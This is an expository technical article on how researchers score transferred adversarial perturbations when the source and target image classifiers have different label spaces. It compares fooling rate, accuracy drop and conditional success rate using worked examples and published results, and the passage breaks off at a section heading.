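# Measuring attack success when source and target models have different label spaces

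## Source models, target models and mismatched labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For images, the alteration is a pattern of small changes to the pixel values, called an adversarial perturbation, which a person will usually not notice. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They used GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset, and calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error. They then moved every value in the direction that would increase the error, by about one step on the 0 to 255 scale that ordinary image files use for each colour value. This changed the network's label for the photograph from "panda" to "gibbon".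 *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the photograph with its labels.

Such a small change can matter because an image has so many values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Goodfellow and colleagues reason from a linear model, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by a small amount in the direction of its weight's sign, all 150,528 changes raise the total. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights were all equally large, random changes would typically shift the total by only about 388 times as much as a single change would (388 is roughly the square root of 150,528). Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply.

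The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. With a budget of 16, no value in the perturbed image x' may differ from its counterpart in the clean image x by more than 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Experiments like those discussed here often use a budget of 10 or 16, far more than was needed in the panda example.

To compute a perturbation this way, an attacker needs access to the inside of a model, which companies seldom give. Attackers usually make the perturbation on a model they do have, the source model (many papers say "surrogate"), and then submit the image to the target model, whose internals they cannot see. If the target model errs as well, the perturbation has transferred. Perturbations do not always transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, perturbed 1,000 ImageNet-style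 images on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16. After one standard attack, ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.9% of them. VGG-16, an older and broadly similar network, mislabelled 57.9%, and ViT, a transformer with a quite different design, mislabelled 14.5%.

### When both models share one list

A model's label space is the set of labels it can give. Here f_t(x) is the label the target model gives to image x, f_s(x) is the source model's label, and y is the true label. In the experiment just described, every model chooses from the same 1,000 labels, so success is easy to define. The attack succeeds if the target model gives the adversarial image x' any wrong label, that is, if f_t(x') ≠ y.

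An attack with that aim is untargeted. In a targeted attack, which is much harder, the attacker picks a particular wrong label in advance, y*, and succeeds only if f_t(x') = y*. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all labelled correctly, attacked each network in turn and tested the results on the other four. Depending on the pair, the other network mislabelled between 61% and 95% of the untargeted images, but it gave the chosen label to at most 4% of the targeted ones. These perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23, whereas no image inside a budget of 16 can exceed 16 on that measure. Perturbing images against four networks at once raised the targeted success rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%.

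Both definitions implicitly assume that the label y is a possible output of both models. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines untargeted transfer as f_t(x') ≠ y, given that f_s(x') ≠ y. Suppose someone perturbs an ImageNet photograph of a pug and submits it to a model that recognises only kinds of places. The model cannot output "pug", so f_t(x') ≠ y holds for every photograph of a pug, including the unperturbed original. The attack therefore scores 100% even if the perturbation has no effect on the target model.

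### How much same-dataset tests can show

Researchers have mostly avoided the problem of mismatched labels by testing between models trained on the same dataset. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, note that the two label sets are typically the same, and the main benchmark of Wang and colleagues still uses a single ImageNet-compatible set in 2026. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?*, criticize this practice. They think people test this way because pretrained networks for the same benchmark are easy to download, and that this has probably made estimates of transfer too optimistic. A real attacker may have no access to the target model's training data. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) similarly points out that people attacking detectors of faked faces rarely share the defender's data distribution.

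The objection is plausible, but Inkawhich and colleagues present it as a likely consequence of common practice and did not measure it. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring it. They built three two-way recognition tasks (bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, men and women) and collected the images for each task twice, once through Bing and once through Google. They then varied the image source, the network design and the balance between the two classes across some 13,000 tests. Mismatches between attacker and victim led to a "non-negligible loss of attack performance". This supports the objection for training data, but the study did not test it for labels, since both sides had the same two labels in every test.

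Inkawhich and colleagues tested attacks between models with different labels by training source and target models on separate groups of 15 broad ImageNet classes, with no class in both. They used only clean test images that the target model got right. When both groups contained some dogs, cats and vehicles, their stronger attack made the target models err on 42.5% to 75.8% of images on average, depending on the pair of classes involved. When the groups had less in common, the range was 43.8% to 60.8%, so the highest rate fell but the lowest did not. The same attack, made on ImageNet models and tried on a scene recogniser with 365 classes, caused errors on 75.6% to 94.8% of images. Error rates evidently depend on more than how much the label lists overlap.

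### Four kinds of mismatch

That scene recogniser is an example of nearly disjoint classes. ImageNet's classes are mostly objects and animals, while those of Places365, the dataset behind the recogniser, are 365 kinds of scene. About ten classes appear in both, including "carousel", "barn" and "volcano". For the other scenes, an attacker can at best find a related ImageNet class, such as "coral reef" for "ocean deep". The source model has no "ocean deep" class, so to get that output from the target model, Inkawhich and colleagues aim for the related class on the source model. They choose it from a table of the target model's labels for ImageNet images (the class correspondence matrix).

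In other cases the two label lists cover some of the same ground but divide it more finely or more coarsely. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to generate perturbations using ImageNet alone, then tests it on seven other classification tasks. One of these is CUB-200-2011, which covers 200 bird species. ImageNet includes some birds, such as the goldfinch and the junco, but has no class for many of the 200 species. CIFAR-10, another of the seven, has coarser labels, with a single class for dogs where ImageNet distinguishes more than 110 breeds. A perturbation that changes the predicted breed succeeds on the source model but may not change the target model's prediction.

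These test sets have become standard. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) uses the same seven, and *NAT* (2025) uses the three fine-grained ones, which cover birds, cars and aircraft. In *NAT*, the target models' average accuracy falls from 90.81% on clean images to 40.94% with one perturbed version of each image. The usual grouping into "coarse" and "fine" can mislead, because the coarse group includes SVHN, a collection of house-number digits whose ten classes are disjoint from ImageNet's rather than coarser versions of them.

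A target model can also perform a different task from the source model. In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) make perturbations on ordinary image classifiers and test them on object detectors, which output a set of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence. This output has no single label to compare with y. The detector may miss the dog, put its box in the wrong place, label it a cat, or find a second dog that is not there, and it may make one of these errors while getting nine other objects right. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines cross-task transfer as the success rate between tasks, but does not specify what counts as success. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) uses a different criterion for each task. For models that match pictures with text, an attack succeeds when the right match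 drops out of the top k results. For models that mark the region a phrase refers to, it succeeds when the intersection over union between that region and the one marked on the clean image (their shared area divided by the area they cover together) is below 0.5.

Finally, the target may be a commercial service whose label set is unknown outside the company. Liu and colleagues sent their images to one such service, Clarifai.com. For a clean photograph of a viaduct, Clarifai returned "bridge", "sight", "arch", "river" and "sky". For the version perturbed towards the ImageNet label "window screen", it returned "window", "wall", "old", "decoration" and "design". "Window screen" is not among these labels, though most readers would count the result as a hit, so Liu and colleagues had to judge such cases by eye.

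Papers use "cross-domain" for several of these situations. Wang and colleagues reserve it for shifts in both task and meaning, and use "cross-dataset" where only the training data differ. *CDTA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines the strict cross-domain setting as one in which the attacker knows nothing about the target model, including its label space. The mismatch can also come from the attacker's side, as in an experiment that went from chest X-rays to ImageNet. The plainest usage is to call transfer cross-domain when the target model learned from different images and different classes, to call it cross-task when the target produces another kind of output, and to state each time which parts of the attack came from elsewhere.

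### Scoring without the source model's labels

Label mismatch does less damage to untargeted attacks than one might expect. In the bird experiment, the images that Zhang and colleagues perturb are bird photographs from the target's own test set, not ImageNet photographs. The attack succeeds, in their formal statement, when

f_t(x') ≠ f_t(x).

The comparison uses only the target model's two outputs, not the source model's label list or the true label. Suppose the target labels a clean photograph "indigo bunting" and the perturbed one "lazuli bunting". The prediction has changed, and it doesn't matter that ImageNet has no lazuli bunting class.

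Li and colleagues state the goal as f_t(x') ≠ y instead, which works equally well because their y comes from the target's dataset and is therefore always one of the target's labels. This condition agrees with requiring a changed prediction whenever the target model labelled the clean image correctly. If the model mislabelled the clean image and gives it the same wrong label after the attack, the image satisfies f_t(x') ≠ y even though the prediction has not changed. Papers do not always report the quantity they define. Zhang and colleagues define success by a changed prediction but report the target model's accuracy on the perturbed images.

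A targeted attack can be scored meaningfully only if the target model's label space includes the chosen label y*. The usual methods also need y* in the source model's label space, because they work by pushing the source model's output towards that label. When the target is a service with an unknown label list, even untargeted attacks are harder to score against the true label, because someone must first decide which of the labels it returns count as correct.

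The names of the measures are also confusing because papers define them differently. Wang and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of all perturbed images that the target model mislabels. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, to exclude the detector's ordinary mistakes. Gu and colleagues use "fooling rate" for the share of images fooling the source model that also fool the target. The term more often means the share of predictions that change, as it does in the table.

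| Measure | What it counts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | Images with f_t(x') ≠ f_t(x), out of all images | The target model's outputs |
| Accuracy after attack | Images with f_t(x') = y, out of all images | True labels from the target's list |
| Accuracy drop | Clean accuracy minus accuracy after attack, in percentage points | True labels from the target's list |
| Conditional success rate | Images with f_t(x') ≠ y, out of those with f_t(x) = y | True labels from the target's list |
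| Targeted success rate | Images with f_t(x') = y*, out of all perturbed images | A chosen label on the target's list |
| Mean average precision (mAP), mean intersection over union (mIoU) | Agreement of predicted boxes or pixel labels with the true ones | True boxes or pixel labels |
| Self-referenced score | Agreement of the output on x' with the output on x, which stands in for the truth | The target model's outputs |

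## Fooling rate as a count of changed predictions

The fooling rate, the share of images with f_t(x') ≠ f_t(x), is the easiest of these measures to compute. Computing it means running the target model on each clean image and its perturbed version, then counting how often the label changes.

The fooling rate comes from work on universal perturbations. Most attacks compute a separate pattern for each image, but Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one pattern that would change the label of almost any image. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern leaves an image's label unchanged, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds it to the pattern and trims the sum to fit the perturbation budget. It stops once the fooling rate, the share of images in the set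 whose labels have changed, reaches a chosen threshold. The paper also reports the fooling rate as a result.

They then measured the same share, which they called the "fooling ratio", on 50,000 ImageNet photographs that the algorithm had not used. With a budget of 10, the share of labels changed by a single pattern ranged from 77.8% on VGG-19 to 93.7% on VGG-F. The pattern made on VGG-19 also changed at least 53.6% of the labels on each of five other networks.

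Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe these images as misclassified, but they counted changes in the predicted label. If a network labels a clean photograph of a barn "church" and the perturbed version "barn", the fooling rate goes up even though the perturbation has corrected a mistake. Such cases hardly matter when nearly every label changes, but they matter more at the lower rates that are common when source and target models differ.

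### Counting without true labels

*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes the fooling rate as the most widely adopted measure for universal perturbations. For transfer, *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) takes the labels for both the clean and the perturbed images from the unseen target model. The measure therefore works on unlabelled photographs and on target models that share no classes with the source.

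*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer et al., 2019) counts changed predictions to measure attacks built with a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Naseer and colleagues used this source model to train a perturbation generator on comics, paintings or X-rays. They then perturbed ImageNet photographs with the generator and ran ImageNet classifiers on them. None of the X-ray network's outputs corresponds to an ImageNet class, but they could still count how many ImageNet labels changed. With a perturbation budget of 10, the generator trained on comics changed 48.47% of VGG-19's predicted labels.

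Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the idea to tasks without single labels, such as depth estimation, by scoring how closely the output on the perturbed image matches the output on the clean one. They consider it an advantage that the score doesn't depend on the ground truth, since a model that performs poorly but never changes its output will correctly appear robust. This is a good argument for using the score to measure stability, but a weaker one for using it to measure harm, because changing one useless answer to another does little damage.

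### Five things that can happen to an image

To see what the fooling rate includes, one has to follow each image from its clean version to its perturbed one. Suppose a target model labels 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and the attack has these effects:

| Label on the clean image | Label on the perturbed image | Images | Has the label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 650 | No |
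| Right | Wrong | 150 | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Yes |
| Wrong | Another wrong label | 90 | Yes |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 90 | No |

The label changes on 150 + 20 + 90 = 260 images, a fooling rate of 26%. The model now labels 670 images correctly instead of 800, so its accuracy has dropped by 13 percentage points. It mislabels 150 of the 800 images it first labelled correctly, a conditional success rate of 18.75%. Its error rate on the perturbed images is 33%, which includes 90 images that kept the same wrong label after the attack.

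All four numbers describe the same attack on the same images. The link between the fooling rate and the accuracy drop is simple to derive. Write each outcome as a share of all images:

- fooling rate = (right to wrong) + (wrong to right) + (wrong to another wrong)
- accuracy drop = (right to wrong) − (wrong to right)

The second line gives (right to wrong) = accuracy drop + (wrong to right). Substituting this into the first gives

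fooling rate = accuracy drop + 2 × (wrong to right) + (wrong to another wrong).

In the example, 13 + 2 × 2 + 9 = 26. The share of images that go from wrong to right appears twice because each of these images raises the fooling rate and reduces the accuracy drop. The fooling rate is therefore never lower than the accuracy drop, and the two are equal only if every image the model first got wrong keeps the same predicted label.

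You can't calculate the fooling rate from the two accuracies alone. If accuracy falls from 80% to 67%, the fooling rate could be anywhere from 13% to 53%. With 1,000 images, it is 53% when all 200 predictions that were wrong become right and 330 that were right become wrong.

When a paper reports both the fooling rate and the accuracy after attack, readers can sometimes work out a minimum share of images that kept the same wrong label. The two figures add up to 100% if every image either changes its predicted label or is classified correctly after the attack, but not both. Images that keep the same wrong label lower the sum, and images that become correct raise it. Naseer and colleagues report both figures for VGG-19 with a budget of 10. For the generator trained on paintings, the fooling rate of 47.12% and accuracy of 46.68% add up to 93.8%, so at least 6.2% of the images kept the same wrong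 label.

The table doesn't include clean accuracy, so the accuracy drop is unknown. We can still compare the drops from two attacks on the same target, because the clean accuracy cancels out. The generator trained on comics has a fooling rate 7.66 points higher than the one trained on X-rays (48.47% against 40.81%), but it lowers VGG-19's accuracy by only 4.33 points more (to 45.78% against 50.11%). The other 3.33 points come from the extra terms in the identity, which count images that VGG-19 had already mislabelled.

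### Inaccurate targets and unfamiliar images

Both extra terms count only images that the target model got wrong before the attack, so the gap between the fooling rate and the accuracy drop cannot exceed twice the clean error rate. That limit is 2 percentage points for a target with 99% clean accuracy and 80 points for one with 60%.

The next table shows how much the two measures differ when only the target's clean accuracy varies. It assumes the same rates as in the example. Of the images first labelled correctly, 18.75% become wrong under attack. Of those first labelled wrongly, 10% become right and 45% get a different wrong label.

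| Clean accuracy | Fooling rate | Accuracy drop (points) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20.6% | 17.3 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 26.0% | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 60% | 33.3% | 7.3 | 26.0 |
| 40% | 40.5% | 1.5 | 39.0 |

The attack is equally effective in every row, with a conditional success rate of 18.75%. But the fooling rate makes it look about twice as effective on the worst target as on the best, and the accuracy drop makes it look almost ineffective on the worst target.

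The assumption that wrong labels change more readily than right ones has some support, though the evidence comes from language models. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared language models with compressed versions of themselves, mostly made by storing the models' numbers less precisely. Accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by at most about 2 points, yet up to 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. That count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the figure on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 43%.

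Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the difference in probability between a model's top two answers. A small disturbance can change the top answer more easily when the margin is small. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. After one form of 4-bit compression, 5.0% of its right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

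Work on compressed models now reports changed answers alongside accuracy. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) does so because a model can change 3% of its answers and keep the same accuracy if the changes go in both directions. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence that models can score the same overall but disagree on individual items.

Compression is closer to a random disturbance than to an attack, so the parallel probably holds best for perturbations that transfer weakly. A strong attack will also change predictions that have wide margins. There is weak evidence of the same pattern in images. Mopuri and colleagues found in 2018 that random noise with a budget of 10 changed 12.9% of the labels predicted by CaffeNet, an old and fairly inaccurate network, but 8.99% of those predicted by the more accurate ResNet-152.

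In the extreme case, none of the target's labels fits the images. Suppose an experimenter gives street scenes to a classifier trained only on birds. Its accuracy is zero before and after the attack, so the accuracy drop is zero. The fooling rate could still be 60%, made up entirely of changes from one wrong species to another. The experimenter would need to check the target's margins on these images. Many are probably narrow, since no class fits, but networks are sometimes very confident about unfamiliar images.

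### One name for several quantities

So far, "fooling rate" has meant the percentage of inputs whose predicted label changes. Naseer and colleagues define it the same way, both in words and in their formula, but their notation is less careful, using y for both the true label and the network's prediction on the clean image. They also use a separate measure, the increase in error rate, which equals the drop in accuracy.

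Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate in two ways in their 2023 survey of transferability. In their list of terms, it is the percentage of images that the target model misclassifies, which is 33% in the worked example. A page later, they use the definition mentioned earlier, the share of images fooling the source model that also fool the target. This second rate can't be computed for the worked example, which doesn't include the source model's results. A weak attack can also score well on it. Suppose one attack fools the source on 900 images and the target on 300 of those, while another fools the source on only 100 and the target on 60 of those. The second attack scores 60% and the first 33%, even though the second fools the target a fifth as often.

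Sun and Sun (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models*, define the fooling rate as the accuracy drop, meaning accuracy on the original examples minus accuracy on the adversarial ones. They studied a network that recognises three-dimensional objects from twelve rendered views, and made the adversarial images using networks that each see a single view. When they perturbed only one of the twelve views, the fooling rate never exceeded 0.41%, which they took as a sign of robustness. The low figure shows that accuracy barely fell, but many more predictions may have changed. Since the network's clean accuracy was 94.5%, a drop of 0.41 points is consistent with changed labels on anywhere from 0.41% to 11.4% of the objects.

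"Fooling rate" has another current meaning, the conditional success rate, which counts only images that the model first classified correctly. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates an attack that places metal reflectors near military vehicles to mislead a recogniser of radar images. It cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for the term "fooling rate", but its formula calculates the conditional success rate, averaged over the vehicle classes. The choice makes little difference there because the recognisers were between 98.8% and 99.7% accurate on clean test images.

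Applied to the worked example, these definitions give:

| Source | What "fooling rate" means | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues; Naseer and colleagues | Images whose label changes, out of all images | 26% |
| Gu and colleagues, list of terms | Images mislabelled after the attack, out of all images | 33% |
| Gu and colleagues, section on evaluation | Images that fool both models, out of those that fool the source | Needs the source model's results |
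| Sun and Sun | Clean accuracy minus accuracy after attack | 13% |
| *SAIPAS* | Images that turn wrong, out of those first labelled correctly | 18.75% |

The choice of test images can remove most of these differences. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, write the fooling rate as a count of changed labels, and object that it treats trivial and serious confusions alike. They evaluated attacks only on 10,000 images that had been correctly classified before the attack. With no clean errors in the test set, every changed label is wrong, so the fooling rate, the accuracy drop, the conditional success rate and the error rate after attack are all equal. A reader therefore needs to know both which formula a paper used and how it chose its images.

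The newer term "attack success rate" isn't used consistently either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) counts every wrong answer, including clean errors, while *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* excludes clean errors. On the worked example, the first definition gives 33% and the second gives 18.75%.

*Shared Vulnerabilities* also divides the transfer rate by the success rate of an attack made directly on the target, to allow for targets that are hard to attack even directly. This does not remove the effect of clean errors. If a target is wrong on 20% of clean images, a perturbation with no effect on it has a "success rate" of 20%. If the direct attack reaches 100%, the normalised score is 0.2, but it should be zero.

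### Fast Feature Fool and the change in fooling rate

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from two fooling rates even when both use the same definition. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017) made universal perturbations without using any images. They started from a random pattern and adjusted it to strongly activate a network's layers one after another, hoping to overwhelm whatever a real image contained. Because they used no training images, they expected the pattern to depend less on the dataset than the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

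To test this, they made perturbations on networks trained on ILSVRC, the 1,000-class ImageNet set, and applied them to networks of the same design trained on Places-205, which has 205 classes of scene. The source and target therefore differed in both training images and classes. For each perturbation they reported

| fooling rate on ILSVRC − fooling rate on Places-205 |,

where the bars mean that the sign is dropped. A smaller change counted as better transfer. Fast Feature Fool had the smaller change on all three network designs, and Mopuri, Garg and Babu concluded that it transferred far better.

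A perturbation that changes no labels on either dataset gets the best possible score on this measure, zero, and so does one that changes 5% of labels on both. A perturbation that changes 90% of labels on ILSVRC and 60% on Places-205 gets a much worse score, 30, although an attacker facing the Places-205 network would prefer it.

This problem affects the comparison they actually made. Their table of changes omits the Places-205 rates, but subtracting each change from the corresponding ILSVRC rate gives an estimate. For the older method, the ILSVRC rates below are the ones Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published. Mopuri, Garg and Babu reran that method from its public code, so their rates may have differed slightly.

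| Network | Older method: ILSVRC rate | Change | Places-205 rate, if it fell | Fast Feature Fool: ILSVRC rate | Change | Places-205 rate, if it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 30.05 | 63.3% | 80.92% | 18.59 | 62.3% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 18.89 | 59.4% | 47.10% | 3.96 | 43.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 24.50 | 54.4% | 56.44% | 6.10 | 50.3% |

If all the rates fell, the older method still changed more labels on Places-205 with every network, though the difference on CaffeNet is too small to mean much. Because the signs are missing, some rates may have risen. The older method's rates on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet must have fallen, since a rise would have taken them above 100%. But if Fast Feature Fool's rate on GoogLeNet rose, it reached 62.5%, which is higher than the older method's rate there. On VGG-16, the older method changed more labels whether the rates rose or fell,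 because its rate was at least 59.4% and Fast Feature Fool's was at most 51.1%.

Assuming again that the rates fell, Fast Feature Fool kept about 92% of its ILSVRC fooling rate on VGG-16 when tested on the other dataset, against 76% for the older method. This is reasonable evidence for Mopuri, Garg and Babu's point that its patterns are less tied to one dataset, but it does not make them the stronger attack on the other dataset.

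An unchanged fooling rate also may not mean unchanged strength. In a separate experiment, Mopuri, Garg and Babu made Fast Feature Fool perturbations directly on networks trained on Places-205, so nothing had to transfer. These changed 78.08% of labels on GoogLeNet, whereas the same method applied directly to the ILSVRC version changed 56.44%. Labels on the Places-205 network seem to be easier to change, so a perturbation could lose much of its strength when transferred from ILSVRC to Places-205 and still have the same fooling rate on both.

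## Accuracy after attack and success among correct images

Accuracy-based measures don't count changes from one wrong label to another, because they depend only on whether the target model's answer is right. Zhang and colleagues report one such measure, accuracy after attack, for the seven target tasks in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*.

Accuracy after attack can be misleading by itself because it also depends on how accurate the classifier was before the attack. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also tested PGD, a standard attack that perturbs each image in many small steps. PGD images made on VGG-16 lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 14.15 points, from 93.78% to 79.63%, and the STL-10 classifier's by 3.27 points, from 77.59% to 74.32%. The STL-10 classifier was less accurate after the attack, even though its accuracy fell less.

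### Four measures and their denominators

Write A for clean accuracy and A' for accuracy after attack. The earlier example of 1,000 images, in which accuracy fell from 80% to 67%, gives these values:

| Measure | Formula | Denominator | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after attack | A' | All images | 67% |
| Absolute drop | A − A' | All images | 13 points |
| Relative drop | (A − A') / A | Images first labelled correctly | 16.25% |
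| Conditional success rate | (right to wrong) / A | Images first labelled correctly | 18.75% |

The relative drop and the conditional success rate share a denominator but differ in what they count. In the example, 150 images went from right to wrong and 20 went the other way. The conditional success rate counts all 150, while the relative drop counts the net loss of 130. In general,

conditional success rate = relative drop + (wrong to right) / A,

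so the relative drop is never the larger of the two. It is also much easier to obtain. Anyone can work it out from two published accuracies, whereas the conditional success rate requires a record of what happened to each image.

Clean accuracy can affect some of these measures without affecting others. Suppose an attack turns half of a target's right answers wrong and corrects none of its mistakes. A target with 90% clean accuracy falls to 45%, and one with 60% falls to 30%. The second target did worse by accuracy after attack, but the first did worse by absolute drop, losing 45 points rather than 30. The relative drop and the conditional success rate are 50% for both.

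The choice of measure matters little for ranking attacks on a single target. Clean accuracy is the same for every attack, so accuracy after attack, absolute drop and relative drop all give the same ranking. Zhang and colleagues mostly use their results this way. The choice matters more when someone compares targets, averages over them or says how much better one attack is than another.

Their headline comparison is an example of the last of these. They write that their method beats earlier attacks by up to 7.71% on the coarse-grained tasks. This is the percentage-point difference between two average accuracies, 67.83% under the earlier attack and 60.12% under their best variant, each averaged over four source models and four targets. Since clean accuracy averaged 85.42%, the earlier attack lowered accuracy by 17.6 points and theirs lowered it by 25.3. One could equally describe the improvement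 as 11% lower accuracy or a 44% larger drop in accuracy.

### Four targets and one average

The basic version of Zhang and colleagues' attack trains a generator to disrupt the features in a middle layer of the source model. The generator then perturbs each target's test images in a single pass. The table below shows the results on the four coarse-grained tasks, with VGG-16 as the source and a perturbation budget of 10. The drops and the last column are calculated from the published accuracies.

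| Target | Test images | Clean accuracy | After attack | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop | Possible conditional success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 93.78% | 57.38% | 36.40 | 38.8% | 38.8% to 45.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 74.27% | 22.47% | 51.80 | 69.7% | 69.7% to 100% |
| STL-10 | 8,000 | 77.59% | 69.45% | 8.14 | 10.5% | 10.5% to 39.4% |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 96.03% | 90.44% | 5.59 | 5.8% | 5.8% to 10.0% |

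The average drop is 25.5 points, but no single target's drop was within 10 points of that. The two CIFAR classifiers lost 44.1 points on average and the other two lost 6.9, so the overall average depends mostly on how many targets of each kind the benchmark includes. Pooling all 54,032 images instead of weighting each dataset equally also lowers the average to 20.2 points, because nearly half the images are house numbers from SVHN.

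Averages can also hide differences between source models. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack of Naseer and colleagues, which later papers call CDA, with several source models. The average accuracy after attack was nearly the same with VGG-16 (65.97%) and ResNet-152 (65.92%). But VGG-16 was the better source by 7 points on CIFAR-100 (32.37% against 39.30%), and ResNet-152 was better by 4 points on SVHN.

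Each coarse-grained dataset had only one target model, so the experiment can't quite show that perturbations from ImageNet transfer well to CIFAR and badly to SVHN. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* points out that the CIFAR targets have a design similar to VGG, which would favour a VGG source. The results with another source fit this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues switched from VGG-16 to DenseNet-169, the drop on CIFAR-10 shrank from 36.40 points to 21.76, while the drop on SVHN grew from 5.59 to 9.91. The drop on SVHN was still much smaller, so the target's design probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

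Random variation in training the generator explains little of it. Zhang and colleagues trained the VGG-16 version five more times from different random starting points, and the accuracy after attack on these four targets had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points.

The last column of the table gives the range of conditional success rates that the two accuracies allow. The low end is the rate if the attack corrected none of the target's mistakes, and the high end is the rate if it corrected as many as the accuracy after attack allows. The range is narrow for SVHN, where the target misclassified only 3.97% of clean images, and wide for STL-10, where it misclassified 22.41%. The true values are probably nearer the low end, since disrupting an image's features should not tend to turn a wrong answer into the right one.

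### What a guessing model still gets right

A perturbation can remove all useful information from an image without reducing accuracy to zero. With K equally common classes, a target that picks labels at random has an accuracy of 1/K, which is 50% with two labels, 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% with 200 bird species. When one class is more common than the others, a model that always predicts that class has an accuracy above 1/K.

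The same damage can produce quite different drops in accuracy depending on the number of classes. If a perturbation reduces a 95% accurate target to random guessing, the relative drop in accuracy is 47% with two classes, 89% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The conditional success rate has the same problem, because a random label is wrong half the time with two classes and 99% of the time with a hundred.

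One correction is to divide the drop by the distance between clean accuracy and guessing:

(A − A') / (A − 1/K).

For the VGG-16 attack, correcting for guessing gives 43.4% on CIFAR-10 and 70.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with uncorrected relative drops of 38.8% and 69.7%. The gap between the datasets barely narrows, so guessing explains little of it. The correction would matter far more for a task with two labels.

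An attack can also push accuracy below chance by systematically steering a model towards wrong answers. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* reports direct attacks on each of 60 detectors that label images as real or fake. One of these attacks, AutoAttack, made a detector label as real, on average, 99.78% of the fakes it had previously caught, whereas random guessing would have mislabeled about half.

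### Birds, cars and aircraft

Zhang and colleagues tested three target networks for each of the three fine-grained datasets, all trained in the same way, so we can roughly separate the effect of the dataset from that of the target's architecture. The next table gives accuracy after the same VGG-16 attack, with the absolute drop in brackets.

| Target network | Birds | Cars | Aircraft | Average drop (points) |
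|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.74% (54.61) | 39.61% (54.74) | 28.92% (63.31) | 57.6 |
| SENet154 | 52.99% (33.82) | 69.90% (23.46) | 60.31% (31.77) | 29.7 |
| SE-ResNet101 | 58.04% (28.52) | 70.17% (22.80) | 46.92% (44.98) | 32.1 |
| Average drop (points) | 39.0 | 33.7 | 46.7 | 39.8 |

Clean accuracy was between 86% and 95% in all nine cases, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain much of the variation in the drops. The choice of network matters more than the choice of dataset, since the average drop varies by 28 points across networks and by 13 across datasets. On the same perturbed photographs, a paper that tested only ResNet-50 would have reported a loss of 58 points, and one that tested only SENet154 would have reported a loss of 30.

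The source model matters about as much. Average accuracy on the nine targets was 58.71% when the generator came from VGG-19 and 29.23% when it came from DenseNet-169. DenseNet-169 was the best of the four sources on the fine-grained tasks, although it was the worst on the coarse-grained ones. Which of the two is the stronger source for cross-domain transfer therefore depends on the targets.

The measurements seem reliable. In *NAT*, a retest of Zhang and colleagues' published VGG-16 generator on the same nine kinds of target gave accuracies within about half a point of theirs. Retraining the generator adds more variation than repeating the test. In the five extra training runs, accuracy on the SENet154 aircraft model ranged from 57.37% to 62.02%, so a difference of two or three points between attacks on that target could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

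### Choosing which images to count

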